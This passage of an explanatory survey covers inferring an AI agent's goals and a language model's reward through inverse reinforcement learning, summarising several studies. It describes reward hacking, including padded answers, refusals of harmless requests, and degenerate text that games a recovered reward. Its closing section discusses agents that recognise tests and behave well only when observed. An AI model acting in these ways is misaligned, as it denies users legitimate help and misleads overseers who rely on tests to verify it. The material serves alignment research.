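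Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. We can ask whether the agent would rather bet on several successes in a row or on a single failure. If the door works 70% of the time, three successes in a row have a 34% chance, four have a 24% chance, and one failure has a 30% chance. An optimal agent would bet on three successes but not on four, from which we can infer that the door works between 68% and 72% of the time. With goals like these, the error falls as $\log n/n$, faster than before.

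The proof also covers environments that the agent can't fully observe, but the goals in the proof refer to the hidden states, so an agent might achieve a goal without being able to tell. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent may be able to act optimally without knowing the underlying environment.

### Watching an agent and testing it

These positive results don't contradict the limits that Bellot and colleagues found, because the two use different data. Bellot and colleagues watch an agent pursue one goal, usually in one environment, and try to predict its choices elsewhere. The positive results assume that we can see an agent's choices across many environments or goals.

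In the medical example, we can distinguish the two world models by giving the second drug to a random fraction $f$ of patients and asking the AI to pick one treatment for everyone. Under the first model, treatment 1 is better whether or not patients take the drug, so the AI never changes its choice. Under the second, treatment 1 is better by 0.2 without the drug and worse by 0.4 with it, so the AI changes its choice when $f$ passes one-third. Asking it to choose for patients who all take the drug would also distinguish the models, but the value of $f$ at which it switches shows how strong its preference is.

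Tests like this require that the agent understands the change and chooses well after it. If the AI had never encountered the second drug and guessed badly, we couldn't learn from its choices what the drug does. Richens and colleagues also note that adapting to new goals requires less causal knowledge than adapting to changed environments. For example, if two variables always change in the same time step, an agent can plan using their joint probabilities without knowing which one causes the other. It would need that causal knowledge to predict what happens when we set one of them directly.

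### Inferring a language model's reward

When a language model writes text, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The next state is the old text with the new token added, so the dynamics are known and only the reward is unknown. When the model uses tools or waits for a person's reply, the dynamics are no longer fully known, because part of the next state comes from the tool or the person.

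Most work on this problem concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it without moving too far from its original behaviour. If this training reaches its optimum, the trained model $\pi_E$ and the original $\pi_0$ satisfy

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_E(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}+c(x)$$

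for every prompt $x$ and response $y$. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalises changes in behaviour, and $c(x)$ can be any number that depends only on the prompt. For example, suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers that of another from 0.2 to 0.1. The first response's reward must then be higher by $\beta\log 6$, or about $1.8\beta$. But we can't compare the rewards of responses to different prompts.

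The formula leaves only one free number per prompt because it treats the whole response as a single action. If it gave each token a separate reward, every partial response would have its own free value, as in other sequential tasks.

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate this reward from the two models' responses, without needing either model's probabilities. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the original. A reward network learns to pick out the trained model's response, choosing each candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(R)$. They prove that the original model's probabilities cancel in this comparison, so the network learns the reward in units of $\beta$, up to the constant for each prompt.

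To test the method, they trained the language model Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and tried to recover each one from 50,000 pairs of responses. The recovered rewards ranked pairs of responses in the same order as the true rewards 84–88% of the time, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They then trained the original model again on each recovered reward. GPT-4 rated the resulting models better than those trained on the true rewards in 46–49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

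In a separate comparison, imitating the trained model's responses gave a win rate of 38.5%, while using the recovered reward gave 48.1%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model, did slightly better at 49.6%. The main reason to recover an explicit reward is therefore to inspect it rather than to copy the behaviour.

Beigi and colleagues used it to look for reward hacking, where a model scores highly without doing what its developers wanted. They split the reward into features and looked for those that were unusually active in known examples of hacking, such as padded answers or refusals of harmless requests. Penalising these features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model continued to refuse harmful ones. They needed about 100–500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, so the method may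 miss kinds nobody has thought of.

The recovered reward also reflects only what RLHF changed, not tendencies the model already had. If the model was as likely to give a flattering answer before RLHF as after it, the formula gives flattery no extra reward, however common it is.

### How uncertain is the recovered reward?

The earlier study *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic text and then tried to recover the reward. The method looks for a reward that scores non-toxic text above toxic text by a margin. It classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. The researchers chose training text that contrasted toxic and non-toxic sentences, so the result shows that the method can recover a goal they already suspected, but doesn't show that it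 can discover an unknown one.

Retraining on the recovered rewards reduced toxicity about as much as the original RLHF had. In the smaller model, the chance of toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% for the original RLHF. In the larger model, both rewards lowered it only slightly, from 23.7% to about 22%.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found that several rewards worked about equally well, although some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. They suggest that these rewards reflect different human preferences. But part of the difference between them may have no effect on behaviour. A reward that gives −10 to toxic text and 0 to other text favours the same responses as one that gives 0 and 10, because the two differ only by a constant.

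In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Each reward is a weighted sum of features taken from the language model. They start with a broad distribution over the weights and update it using pairs of responses from a model before and after training, assuming the trained model's response is usually better. They update in five rounds, each starting from the previous round's result.

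With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a measure of the distribution's volume (the log-determinant of its covariance) was −196 with a single round and −897 with sequential updates. The difference is large because the measure adds up contributions from every weight. If there is one weight for each of the model's 2,048 internal dimensions, the uncertainty about a typical weight was only about 16% lower with sequential updates.

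The reduction still mattered when the researchers used the reward for training. A model trained on the reward recovered after the first round hacked it, avoiding toxic words by producing repetitive or incoherent text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward did. The method also worked on a harder task, predicting which responses a separate reward model would rate as more helpful. It was about 73% accurate, and a model with 8 billion parameters did hardly better than one with 1 billion.

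Bou and colleagues describe the narrowing distribution as a reduction in non-identifiability, but uncertainty that shrinks with more data of the same kind is statistical. The narrowing also can't show whether the assumed form of the reward is right. They found a correlation of 0.989 between a response's distance from the training data and the uncertainty about its reward, which could help auditors spot unfamiliar cases. Much of this correlation follows from the form of the model, though, because an error in a feature's weight matters more when the feature has an extreme value.

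A reward is easier to inspect when it uses only a few understandable features. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) learn such a reward from demonstrations of good responses. They train a small classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own responses using only these features, and use its score as the reward. Using this reward to choose among responses improved the model, as did training on it. A single model could also learn to adapt its answers to different audiences.

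### When the agent can tell that it is being tested

All these methods assume that the agent acts the same way in the data as it does elsewhere. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that identifiability results for IRL no longer apply if we can observe an agent for only a limited time and it can recognise a test and change its behaviour. An agent that pursues the intended goal only during tests produces the same test data as one that always pursues it.

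We can treat "being tested" as part of the state. The agent's behaviour outside tests is then like the deterministic expert's behaviour in rooms it never visits, so more tests of the same kind can't reveal it. We would need observations from ordinary use, tests that the agent can't tell apart from ordinary use, or evidence about how it makes decisions.
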